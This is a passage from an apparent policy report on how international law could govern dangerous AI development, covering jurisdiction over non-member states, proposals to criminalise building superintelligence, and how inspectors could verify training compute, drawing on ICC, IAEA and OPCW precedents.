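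These premises would establish authority over AI development everywhere only if the members already had power over what happens in Country A and could pass it on. They have such power over genocide and torture, because each of them could prosecute those crimes under universal jurisdiction. The international lawyer Dapo Akande, whom Sadat quotes, finds it "extraordinary and incoherent" to let states prosecute such crimes separately but not together. *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States* (Sekulow and Ash, 2020) sets out to refute his arguments. But even if Akande is right, members have no comparable power over AI training. They can regulate a training run in Country A only if they have some link to it, so they can delegate only the power that link gives them.

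Critics of the ICC express the general objection with a Latin maxim from property law, *nemo dat quod non habet* (nobody can give what they do not have). Michael Newton, an American law professor, applied it to Afghanistan. The Afghan government had agreed that only the United States could try American soldiers for crimes in Afghanistan. Newton argued that it therefore had no jurisdiction over those soldiers left to pass to the Court.

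Stahn (2016), in *The ICC, Pre-Existing Jurisdictional Treaty Regimes*, replies that Newton confuses the authority to make law with the authority to enforce it. The agreement limited what Afghan courts and police could do to American soldiers. Afghanistan still had underlying authority over crimes on its soil and could give the ICC jurisdiction over them. In 2019, the Court's judges also held that the agreement did not prevent them from exercising jurisdiction.

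Sadat argues that states creating an international court collectively confer a new power on it, defined by international law and the founding treaty, rather than handing over parts of their own power. States often create international courts to do what they cannot do themselves. For example, the International Court of Justice can settle a dispute between two sovereign states, which no national court can do. If the ICC had only the powers that states handed over, Sadat argues, it could not try Russians for crimes against humanity in Ukraine, because Ukraine had no legislation on these crimes at the time.

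The judges have not settled the question. In the Myanmar case, they described territorial jurisdiction under customary law as "the maximum the States Parties could have transferred to the Court", which suggests delegation. They also said that states transfer all the powers an organisation needs for its purposes, which is closer to the view of Sadat, who calls the judges' reasoning "slightly confused".

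Both replies to Newton are convincing for the ICC, but neither gives much support to an AI regulator. Stahn's depends on a member having authority over the place where the crime happened, and no member has authority over a data centre in A. Sadat's would allow a regulator to hold powers that none of its members has, but only on the condition that an international court tries only acts that are crimes under international law, whatever national law says. States have been slow to add to these crimes. They left terrorism out of the Rome Statute, and a campaign to add ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, has not yet succeeded. The International Court of Justice is of little use as a model either, because it hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

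One objection to the ICC is stronger against an AI regulator. Madeline Morris, another American critic, argued that when the Court tries officials for carrying out government policy, it is judging a dispute between states, which requires the consent of both. The ICC has a good answer for atrocities, because international law already forbids every government to commit them. But no general rule forbids Country A to license a very large training run. If A had licensed one, a regulator that punished the company for training there would be punishing A's lawful policy, and A could fairly object that it had never agreed to the regulator's limit.

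The European Union is in some ways a better model than a criminal court. Sadat accepts that its members have transferred sovereign powers to it, and the EU uses those powers to regulate companies as well as governments. A similar body could fine a company from A for selling an unlicensed model in D, but could not license, inspect or close the data centre in A. So states can lawfully give a regulator considerable authority over people and companies from non-member states, but not general authority over what happens inside those states.

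### Who goes first

A regulator with delegated powers would share them with the states that delegated them. The ICC manages this overlap through complementarity. Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the Court must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. If no state is acting, the Court may go ahead. In 2020 its prosecutor closed a preliminary examination of alleged British war crimes in Iraq on grounds of complementarity.

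The Court itself makes the final decision on whether a state's efforts are good enough, so Stahn sees complementarity as a responsibility that states must meet, not a right to keep cases for themselves. He adds that a state may count as unable to act if its law does not prohibit the conduct. Under an AI treaty, country A might ask the regulator to leave a case to its own authorities, but if training of any size was legal in A, those authorities would have nothing to investigate.

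Country C's authorities would usually deserve the first chance to act, since the company, its managers and many of its records are probably there. But waiting for them could take too long. Afghanistan asked the ICC to defer to its own investigations, which put the Court's investigation on hold. The prosecutor applied to resume in September 2021, and the judges gave permission thirteen months later. Developers can start and finish a frontier training run in well under that time. A regulator that used complementarity would need short deadlines for national authorities, and the power to order a pause while it decided whether they were doing enough.

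If any state could also prosecute AI crimes, the treaty would need a rule for states with no link to the case. Most commentators think the ICC should defer to such states too. Langer would instead give the Court a weak form of priority over them, because its members have explicitly consented to it and far more states take part in running it. The same rule for AI would place the regulator behind C's authorities but ahead of a country with no link to the case that wanted to try the company's managers.

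### Reach through markets and chips

A regulator's rules could also spread to non-members without any legal authority over them, if members used their ordinary legal power over their own markets and exports. Such market and export restrictions bind only companies that want to sell to members or buy from them, and a company can escape them by giving up that trade. They also create no duty for the government of A.

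Their success depends on how much companies need the members, and the evidence from Europe is mixed. Völkerrechtsblog contrasts the EU's data protection rules, which changed practice around the world, with its AI Act, which by July 2026 had not had the influence abroad that was hoped for. It may be too early to judge, because the EU is still phasing the Act in. Market pressure is weak against a government that trains models for its own army or intelligence services, because such a government has no foreign customers to lose. Restricting its access to chips would affect it more, as long as it could not make its own or buy them elsewhere.

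### One model and four countries

In the case of the model trained in A, each idea gives power to different people.

| What "universal" means | Who may make the rule | Who may judge | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state may prosecute, if states agree on an AI crime | Every state | Any state's courts, over individuals such as the company's managers | Police in any state that a suspect enters |
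| Nearly every state joins, but A stays out | B, C and D, through the treaty and their own laws | Courts in B, C and D | National authorities in B, C and D, and the regulator's inspectors if the treaty admits them |
| The regulator has authority over non-members, through delegated powers | The members, where they have a link to the conduct | The regulator, over the company and its staff, including for what they did in A | The members on their own territory, at the regulator's request |
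| Companies need members' markets or chips | Each member, for its own market and exports | Members' courts, in disputes about access | Members, by refusing sales |

In every row, the ban on enforcement abroad protects the data centre in A. The ICC works under the same limit. Article 4 of the Rome Statute lets the Court act on the territory of its members, and on the territory of other states only by agreement.

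Country C has the strongest position among the members because it may forbid its company to train such a model anywhere, and may fine the company or prosecute its managers at home. If C delegated this power, the regulator could judge the company for its conduct in A without A's permission, but would still rely on C to collect the fine.

Country B can seize the server, though by then the company may have copied the weights elsewhere. It is less clear whether B can also punish the company for the model. In March 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published a draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the office did not treat the mere transit of data through a member state as enough for jurisdiction, but recognised that cloud computing might place conduct in more than two states at once. Storing a model to sell access to it goes well beyond transit. A treaty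 could remove the doubt by making it a violation to store or run an unlicensed model.

Country D can prosecute the person who attacked the hospitals, if its police can find him. Its claim against the company is weaker but still plausible. Altiorem's *Draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes under the Rome Statute*, a summary of the same draft, lists harm in a member state among the possible grounds for jurisdiction. D would have to show that the harm was part of the company's offence, or persuade a court that effects in its territory are enough for jurisdiction.

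Most of these powers disappear if the company comes from A, keeps the weights there and has not yet released the model. The members then have no company to punish, no server to seize and no injured patients. They could still legislate on the ground that the model threatens their security, and could stop selling chips to A. But a regulator would need A's permission to examine the model before its release.

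## Could dangerous AI development become a universal crime?

The members would have more power over the managers of such a company if training the model were itself a crime under universal jurisdiction. Any state could then try managers who entered its territory, even if they, the company and the data centre all belonged to a state outside the treaty. The data centre itself would stay out of reach. The argument for creating such a crime has four premises:

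1. Dangerous AI development threatens every state, wherever it happens.
2. The state where it happens may be unwilling to stop it.
3. Lawmakers can define the offence clearly enough for courts to punish it.
4. Enough states agree to treat it as a crime of concern to all.

Supporters of universal jurisdiction over torture and genocide give similar reasons, so the argument needs no new theory of jurisdiction. However, it depends on all four premises. If courts cannot tell what the offence is, or if few states regard it as criminal, even a grave danger does not give those courts universal jurisdiction.

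### A danger to every state

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The British MP Alex Sobel, who proposed a national ban in September 2026, argues in PoliticsHome that nobody would control such a system, and that it would endanger the rest of the world as much as the country that built it. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites warnings of extinction from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and adds that the heads of leading AI companies have acknowledged the risk. If these warnings are right, governments have as much reason to worry about a training run abroad as about one at home.

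Unlike a court trying a torturer, which can hear from victims, a court trying an AI developer might have only a forecast on which experts disagree. International law does sometimes punish people before any harm occurs. Under the Genocide Convention, publicly inciting others to commit genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it. But people who incite genocide want it to happen, while most AI developers hope to build something useful. The comparison supports punishing developers who mean to cause a catastrophe, and perhaps those who know one is likely and carry on. It does little to justify punishing people who sincerely believe their model is safe.

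Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for the argument, because they endanger people outside the country that builds them, yet states have never made building them a universal crime. The closest they have come is a 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism, which makes it a crime to build a radioactive device in order to kill people and requires its parties to extradite or prosecute suspects. The convention exempts the official activities of armed forces and takes no position on whether states may use nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that followed this convention would cover a rogue developer but not a military laboratory doing the same work.

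### Governments that expect to gain

The second premise is plausible for AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump saying in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this has little reason to prosecute its leading AI company.

A state may have honest reasons for letting an AI company continue development, such as a belief that the risk is small or that its own safety rules are good enough. If other states could treat this as unwillingness to act, they could override its policy whenever they disagreed with it. A treaty could avoid this problem by counting a state as unwilling only if it had accepted a limit on AI development and then ignored violations. But that would leave out the states that never accepted the limit, which are the main reason for interest in universal jurisdiction.

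An unwilling government would also keep the suspects and the evidence at home. The threat of arrest abroad might still deter some AI researchers, since many work for international companies and attend conferences in other countries, and would not want to spend the rest of their careers in one country. It would probably be less of a deterrent to staff on a secret military programme.

Another difficulty is that trials take place after the offence. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, there may be no courts left by then, so the law would have to punish earlier steps, before anyone knew whether the project would succeed.

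### Three candidate offences

Lawmakers could attach criminal liability at several points between training a model and using it to kill.

| Offence | Example | New law needed |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to commit an existing international crime | A commander uses an AI system to find and kill members of an ethnic group | None |
| Knowingly exceeding a treaty's training limit | A company hides a training run five times larger than the treaty allows | A treaty limit, and laws that make breaking it a crime |
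| Deliberately trying to build superintelligence | A laboratory sets out to build a system that no government could stop | A new definition of the crime, accepted by many states |

Prosecuting genocide committed with AI requires no new law, because existing law applies whatever tool the offender uses. Scher-Zagier (2025), in *Jurisdictional Creep*, compares AI to cars. Criminals use cars all the time, but there is no treaty on crimes committed with motor vehicles.

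However, this offence would rarely apply to the developer. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps someone else commit a crime is generally guilty of assisting only if they meant to make the crime easier. A company that sold the commander a general-purpose model without knowing his plans would not have meant to do so. The existing crimes also do not cover a dangerous model that nobody has used yet.

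A training limit is much easier to apply to developers. The clearest proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. This "ISIA draft", named after the International Superintelligence Agency it would create, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A prosecutor could calculate the computation used in a run from records of chip use. If the crime required knowing that the run exceeded the limit, an engineer whose managers had lied about the total would be protected.

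Exceeding the draft treaty's training limit is wrong mainly because the treaty forbids it, which makes it hard to treat as a universal crime. The drafters describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would break the draft treaty's limit but would not be covered by the US bill. Countries can reasonably choose different limits, as they do for speeding, but few people would consider this kind of offence comparable to torture. A treaty could still require members to extradite or prosecute offenders, as the hijacking treaties do.

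Deliberately trying to build superintelligence seems grave enough to be a universal crime, but it is far harder to define. The ISIA draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody can safely test for. A company's statements might show what it was trying to build, but the word "superintelligence" is becoming less useful as evidence. Trump has announced that he will use it for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

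The ISIA draft partly avoids the problem by assuming that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. That assumption may be sensible when an agency has to decide quickly whether to inspect a data centre, but it would be unfair in a criminal trial. A weather institute that trained an oversized forecasting model without permission would have to prove that it had not been trying to build something capable of destroying humanity. The Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused.

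### What national drafters have tried

Two bills from September 2026 show how hard the definition is even within one country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Stan, it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so whether an engineer goes to prison could depend on whether a system has to match people or beat them.

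The bill also prohibits systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors have said today's models can already automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems that companies now run. It adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but this criticism rests on the sponsors' own statements. The sponsors might reply that they want those systems stopped. Even so, a universal crime with the same wording would expose AI engineers worldwide to prosecution for ordinary work at large companies.

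Sobel's bill for the United Kingdom instead defines superintelligence as AI able to seriously damage British security by neutralising or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This wording comes from the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text published by ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill. A court could examine such an ability more concretely than a threat to humanity. The definition would need changes to work worldwide, because a model that could overpower the police of a small state might not be able to overpower those of a large one.

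ControlAI's draft would punish people who intend to develop superintelligence and people who recklessly disregard the risk of doing so. It presumes that the risk was substantial if the accused's work materially improved one of several listed AI abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human direction. The prosecution must still show that the accused ignored the risk when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Judges would therefore have to decide what a reasonable AI developer does, even though leading developers disagree about it.

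Lawmakers can define a training limit clearly, but they have not yet found a definition of superintelligence that a criminal court could apply with confidence. The Rome Statute requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly and to resolve any doubt about it in the accused's favour, so a vaguely defined offence might lead to few convictions even if states adopted it.

### Extending crimes against humanity

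It might be quicker to extend a crime that states already accept. In an explanatory note, the ISIA draft suggests that states "may wish to explore expanding the concept of crimes against humanity" to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The idea appears only in this note, and the treaty's articles leave penalties for banned research to each state. The drafters also say they are not well versed in international law.

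The concept of crimes against humanity would have to expand to cover dangerous AI development, since it requires an attack on civilians that the accused knows about. Someone who used an AI system to exterminate a population would already meet that test, but someone who trained a model in the hope of curing diseases would not.

The words "at the expense of" leave open the most important question, which is whether the accused must intend to harm people or only know that the work might end in disaster. A crime that required intent would cover almost nobody, but if knowledge were enough, it could cover the heads of several leading companies, who have acknowledged the risk of extinction and continued. The drafters presumably want to deter these company heads, but it is much harder to persuade governments that they belong in the same category as the organisers of massacres.

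Changing the Rome Statute would also achieve less than it seems. Adopting an amendment takes a two-thirds majority if the members cannot agree by consensus, and the Court may not prosecute a new crime committed by the nationals or on the territory of a member that has not accepted the amendment. The amendment would not by itself give national courts universal jurisdiction. When the members gave the Court power over the crime of aggression, which covers leaders who wage illegal wars, they excluded the nationals of non-member states unless the Security Council refers the case. A similar exclusion for dangerous AI development would apply to nationals of the United States and China, which are not members and where much of the most advanced AI development takes place.

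### The example of ecocide

In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed a definition of ecocide for the Rome Statute. It covers unlawful or wanton acts by people who know their acts are substantially likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". Prosecutors could bring charges before the damage occurred, as they would also need to do for an AI offence. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed an amendment to add ecocide to the Statute in September 2024.

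A similar definition for AI might make it a crime to train a model knowing that it is substantially likely to cause mass death. This is better than a vague reference to superintelligence, because it specifies the harm and what the accused must know. But it would catch very few people, because developers who put the risk of catastrophe at a few per cent could say that they did not consider it substantial, and prosecutors would have trouble proving them wrong.

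The panel's definition of "wanton" refers to damage clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits, so judges have to weigh the two. That is difficult even for a mine or a dam, where they would have some experience to draw on. In an AI case, they might have to compare a small chance of human extinction with the benefits of new medicines that do not exist yet.

Ecocide is a stronger candidate than dangerous AI development because its damage is visible and measurable, and some of the states proposing the crime are already suffering from environmental change. Belgium has put a version of it into its criminal code. The AI campaign has no comparable record of harm or group of victim states. It may face fewer opponents, since far fewer companies train frontier models than pollute, but those companies and their governments are powerful. Campaigners began using the word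 "ecocide" more than fifty years ago, and AI will probably advance too quickly for a campaign of that length.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

States can move faster when they write a treaty about crimes they already recognise. The UN General Assembly adopted the Cybercrime Convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, five years after setting up the committee that negotiated it. The convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force. Much of it concerns offences such as breaking into computers and interfering with data, which a European treaty, the Budapest Convention, had covered since 2001. Scher-Zagier reports that the Budapest Convention had 78 parties by February 2025, so governments had long experience with these crimes. They have no such experience with an offence of training AI, which the new convention does not create.

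Article 22 sets out which states may prosecute. A party must establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory or on its ships and aircraft. It may also do so when the offender or victim is its national, when the offence is against the state itself, or when a suspect is on its territory and it does not extradite them. This last option resembles universal jurisdiction, but covers only the convention's offences. If someone used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, these rules could apply to the attacker without a special law on AI.

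Scher-Zagier mainly criticises jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality. He argues that the negotiators paid little attention to this power because they were busy fighting over the list of offences. When France adopted an unlimited version in 1989, its justice minister called it "manifest imperialism that is difficult to justify". Scher-Zagier also considers the power unnecessary because other grounds of jurisdiction already cover cybercrime. If states insist on keeping it, he would limit it to violent offences that are crimes everywhere.

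His example is an American journalist who finds an unprotected company database in the United States and reports that it exposes the personal data of Russian citizens. Russia could treat this as a crime against its nationals and ask Turkey to arrest her when she passes through Istanbul. She could invoke the convention's human rights provisions, but he doubts that they are enforceable. The United States was less concerned when it supported the convention, arguing that states may not use it to facilitate such abuses.

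The criticism is stronger for AI. Copying Article 22 into an AI treaty would let a state prosecute a foreign developer whenever it could claim that a model had harmed one of its citizens. A popular model has users in nearly every country, so almost any government could make that claim. If the treaty also defined the offence vaguely, developers could not know in advance which governments might regard them as criminals.

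### What states claimed in 2026

No state is known to claim the power to prosecute foreigners for developing AI abroad when it has no link to them or their work. Even legislators who want to ban superintelligence have not proposed this. ControlAI's draft aims to prevent its development "within the United Kingdom" and to make progress towards an international agreement. The summary by Sanders and Casar provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years, but deals with development elsewhere through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

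Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Their objection is a reason to want a ban that also covers foreign competitors, but it also shows why governments hesitate to act first.

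The fourth premise therefore fails for now. No state has yet prosecuted anybody for trying to build superintelligence, so there is no state practice to support a customary crime. A treaty could come sooner if the main AI powers wanted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China. However, Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Unless the United States and China agreed to it, a new crime would mostly bind states that train few frontier models.

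### Prosecuting a rival's researchers

Universal jurisdiction over AI development would give governments a motive for abuse that universal jurisdiction over torture seldom does. AI researchers know things that rival states would like to learn, and they work for companies that compete with those states' own. A state could arrest a visiting engineer on suspicion of working towards superintelligence, demand technical records as evidence and later offer to exchange the engineer for a prisoner abroad. If the offence were broad enough to cover normal work at a large AI company, prosecutors might not need to invent any facts.

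Immunity would make this worse, because a serving foreign minister who had helped approve a dangerous programme would be safe from other countries' courts, while an engineer at a private company would not. Researchers who study dangerous abilities to guard against them would also be at risk of prosecution, because they sometimes have to produce those abilities in a test model. Under ControlAI's draft, people accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes.

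The accepted universal crimes carry some of this danger too, and states have not abandoned them. But everybody agrees that torture is wrong, and a court can examine whether it happened. With AI, an honest prosecutor and a malicious one might bring the same charge on the same evidence.

Drafters could reduce the risk by limiting the crime to senior people who knowingly ordered a violation, and by giving the suspect's own state the first chance to investigate. They could also forbid any prosecution until an international body had confirmed that the training run exceeded the limit. A hostile government might still arrest someone at its own airport, but other states would have a clear ground for refusing to extradite suspects or share evidence. The confirmation requirement would depend on the body's ability to find out what had happened inside the data centre.

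## Fact-finding: who establishes what happened, and with what access

Fact-finding means establishing what happened, or what is true, without deciding on a sanction. An AI regulator might do three kinds. Scientific assessment is the study of how dangerous a technology is in general, which is the job of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Routine checking compares what states or companies declare with what inspectors find, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. An investigation looks into a particular accident or accusation.

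A body equipped to answer one kind of factual question may be unable to answer another. For example, scientists who can show that a class of models is dangerous usually have no right to enter a data centre and find out whether a company has trained such a model.

| | Scientific assessment | Routine checking | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Permission to study a subject and publish | A treaty duty on states to declare sites and admit inspectors | Power to open an inquiry quickly, ideally without the accused state's agreement |
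| Access | Published research, and whatever companies volunteer | Declared sites and records, on a regular schedule | Any relevant place, document or witness, at short notice |
| Staff | Scientists, often part-time | Permanent inspectors and analysts | Forensic specialists and trained interviewers |
| Standard of proof | A stated degree of confidence | No unexplained gap between the declaration and the findings | Often "reasonable grounds to believe", which is enough for a report but not for a criminal conviction |

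### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has decades of experience of routine checking. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They also accept inspections, called safeguards, which verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes an annual cycle:

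1. The agency gathers what it can about a state's nuclear activities and compares this with the state's own declarations.
2. It chooses the checks that suit that state.
3. Inspectors carry out the checks and identify anything that needs following up.
4. The agency draws a conclusion about whether the state is keeping its promises.

Originally, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors could visit only sites that states had declared, and only parts of those. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared sites had almost entirely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In 1992 the agency also found that North Korea had diverted plutonium from a declared reactor and hidden this from inspectors.

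The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which each state may choose to accept. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol covers the whole chain from uranium mines to nuclear waste. It also lets inspectors take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. Inspectors must usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting.

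According to a US government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA must also give its reasons for a visit in writing. If it finds an inconsistency, it normally gives the state a chance to explain before inspectors ask for access. It can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 locations in 2024. It concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 92, it could conclude this only about declared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same figure of 75 for 2025. An AI inspectorate would need to word its findings just as carefully, because "the declared chips stayed within the limit" is a much weaker finding than "nobody in this country exceeded the limit".

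### Iran since June 2025

During a long investigation in Iran, IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) concluded that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared material and activities at three locations, which the agency linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors can collect uranium particles decades later, but a training run leaves no comparable trace, so investigators may have little to examine once the records are gone.

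On 12 June the agency's board of 35 governments found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. As of November 2026, the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

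Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency back into any of the bombed sites. Before the attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency has lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where the material is, but it has not found that Iran diverted the uranium.

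Iran blames the attacks, and told the agency that routine inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuous aggression, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that no technical reason prevented access. Iran's argument has some force, since the sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026. However, inspectors have visited the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, so the danger does not rule out all inspections.

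In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. A month later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was at the Council, still asking for access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

An AI treaty should therefore specify in advance what happens if a state shuts inspectors out. For example, the state could lose its status as compliant without being declared guilty of a violation. The treaty also needs to prohibit attacks on inspected sites, because governments will hesitate to declare their data centres if doing so might help an enemy choose targets.

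### Chemical weapons: what happened and who did it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites much as the IAEA does. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, which that state may not refuse. No member has ever requested one (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

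When reports of chlorine attacks in Syria multiplied in 2014, the OPCW's director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them. Its investigators interview witnesses and doctors, and collect samples and medical records. They seal the samples and log everyone who handles them. Independent laboratories then analyse the samples.

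OPCW investigators could not safely reach Khan Shaykhun after the attack there in April 2017. They relied on interviews, medical evidence and samples from outside the town, and still concluded that the victims had been exposed to sarin or a similar nerve agent. A team entered Douma two weeks after the attack there on 7 April 2018, and the OPCW reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Leaked documents later showed that some staff had disputed this, but the OPCW stood by its conclusion.

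The UN and the OPCW jointly ran another body to identify those responsible. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the body's mandate in the Security Council, and the body closed that November. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to create their own attribution team, which the Security Council could not close.

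In January 2023 this team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the Douma attack, which killed 43 people. A year later it attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack in Marea to the Islamic State group, which weakens the charge that it exists only to accuse the Syrian government. Syria and Russia rejected the findings against Syria.

The two-stage design lets investigators confirm an attack even if they cannot yet prove who ordered it. An AI regulator could similarly report that someone had exceeded a training limit at a data centre before it knew whether the owner, a customer or a government was responsible. But the Douma investigation took almost five years, and an AI regulator would usually need an answer before the company released the model.

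### Aviation accidents: facts without blame

Governments have also agreed rules for investigating air accidents, in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The state where the aircraft crashed normally leads the inquiry. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

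The only purpose of the inquiry is to prevent further accidents, so it does not assign blame or legal liability. The rules also restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit mistakes if the investigators are not collecting evidence against them.

Ukraine handed the safety inquiry into flight MH17 to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch Safety Board reported in October 2015 that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down, but did not say who had fired it. In 2022, a separate criminal investigation led to the conviction of three men in their absence.

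The system works less well when the state leading the inquiry is also the suspect. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran led the inquiry, and its final report blamed human error by an air defence operator. Canada and Ukraine, which had both lost many people, rejected the report as inadequate.

An inquiry that does not assign blame would suit an accident in which a model caused harm that its developer had tried to prevent. It would work poorly for a company that had hidden a training run, because such a company would have little reason to help investigators. A regulator could run both this kind of inquiry and one that assigns blame if different staff handled them and the accident investigators did not pass on confidential statements.

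### What inspectors could see in a data centre

An AI inspectorate would have little existing verification to build on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

Inspectors could start by counting chips. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the ISIA draft. Ten chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three years to reach it. If inspectors could be sure a site had held only ten chips for the past year, they could rule out a violation there. A thousand such chips could reach the limit in less than twelve days, so at a larger site inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been doing.

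| Evidence | What it can establish | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How much computation a site could perform | Feasible at declared sites |
| Power use | Roughly how hard the site is working | Usable now, but cannot identify AI training by itself |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but does not cover developers' own data centres |
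| Training records | What the developer says it trained | Inspectors could rerun parts of the work to check; cryptographic proof is still immature |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Tamper-resistant versions still need research |
| Staff interviews | What a project was for, and whether managers hid anything | Usable now, but depends on honest witnesses |

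Power use can suggest that a site is training AI, but can't confirm it on its own. Ansari points out that climate modelling can look much like AI training on an electricity meter. Nobody has published figures for how often inspectors would mistake one for the other.

Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to mislead it. Even at that rate, it would misjudge about 500 of every 10,000 jobs. Inspectors could use such results to decide where to look, but should not base an accusation on them alone.

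Chips that counted their own operations would provide much better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable counters, and another four years to put them into enough chips. A treaty that took effect sooner would depend on inspectors on site.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about declared sites. They propose combining resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and verify that they stayed off. Shutdown is persuasive as a last resort, because it is much easier to confirm that a chip is idle than to find out what a busy one is doing. But a treaty that often relied on shutdowns would stop a lot of harmless work.

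Koopmanschap and Barten also think a treaty body could track nearly all new AI chips, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Their paper covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would let inspectors into these factories.

### Hidden chips and small experiments

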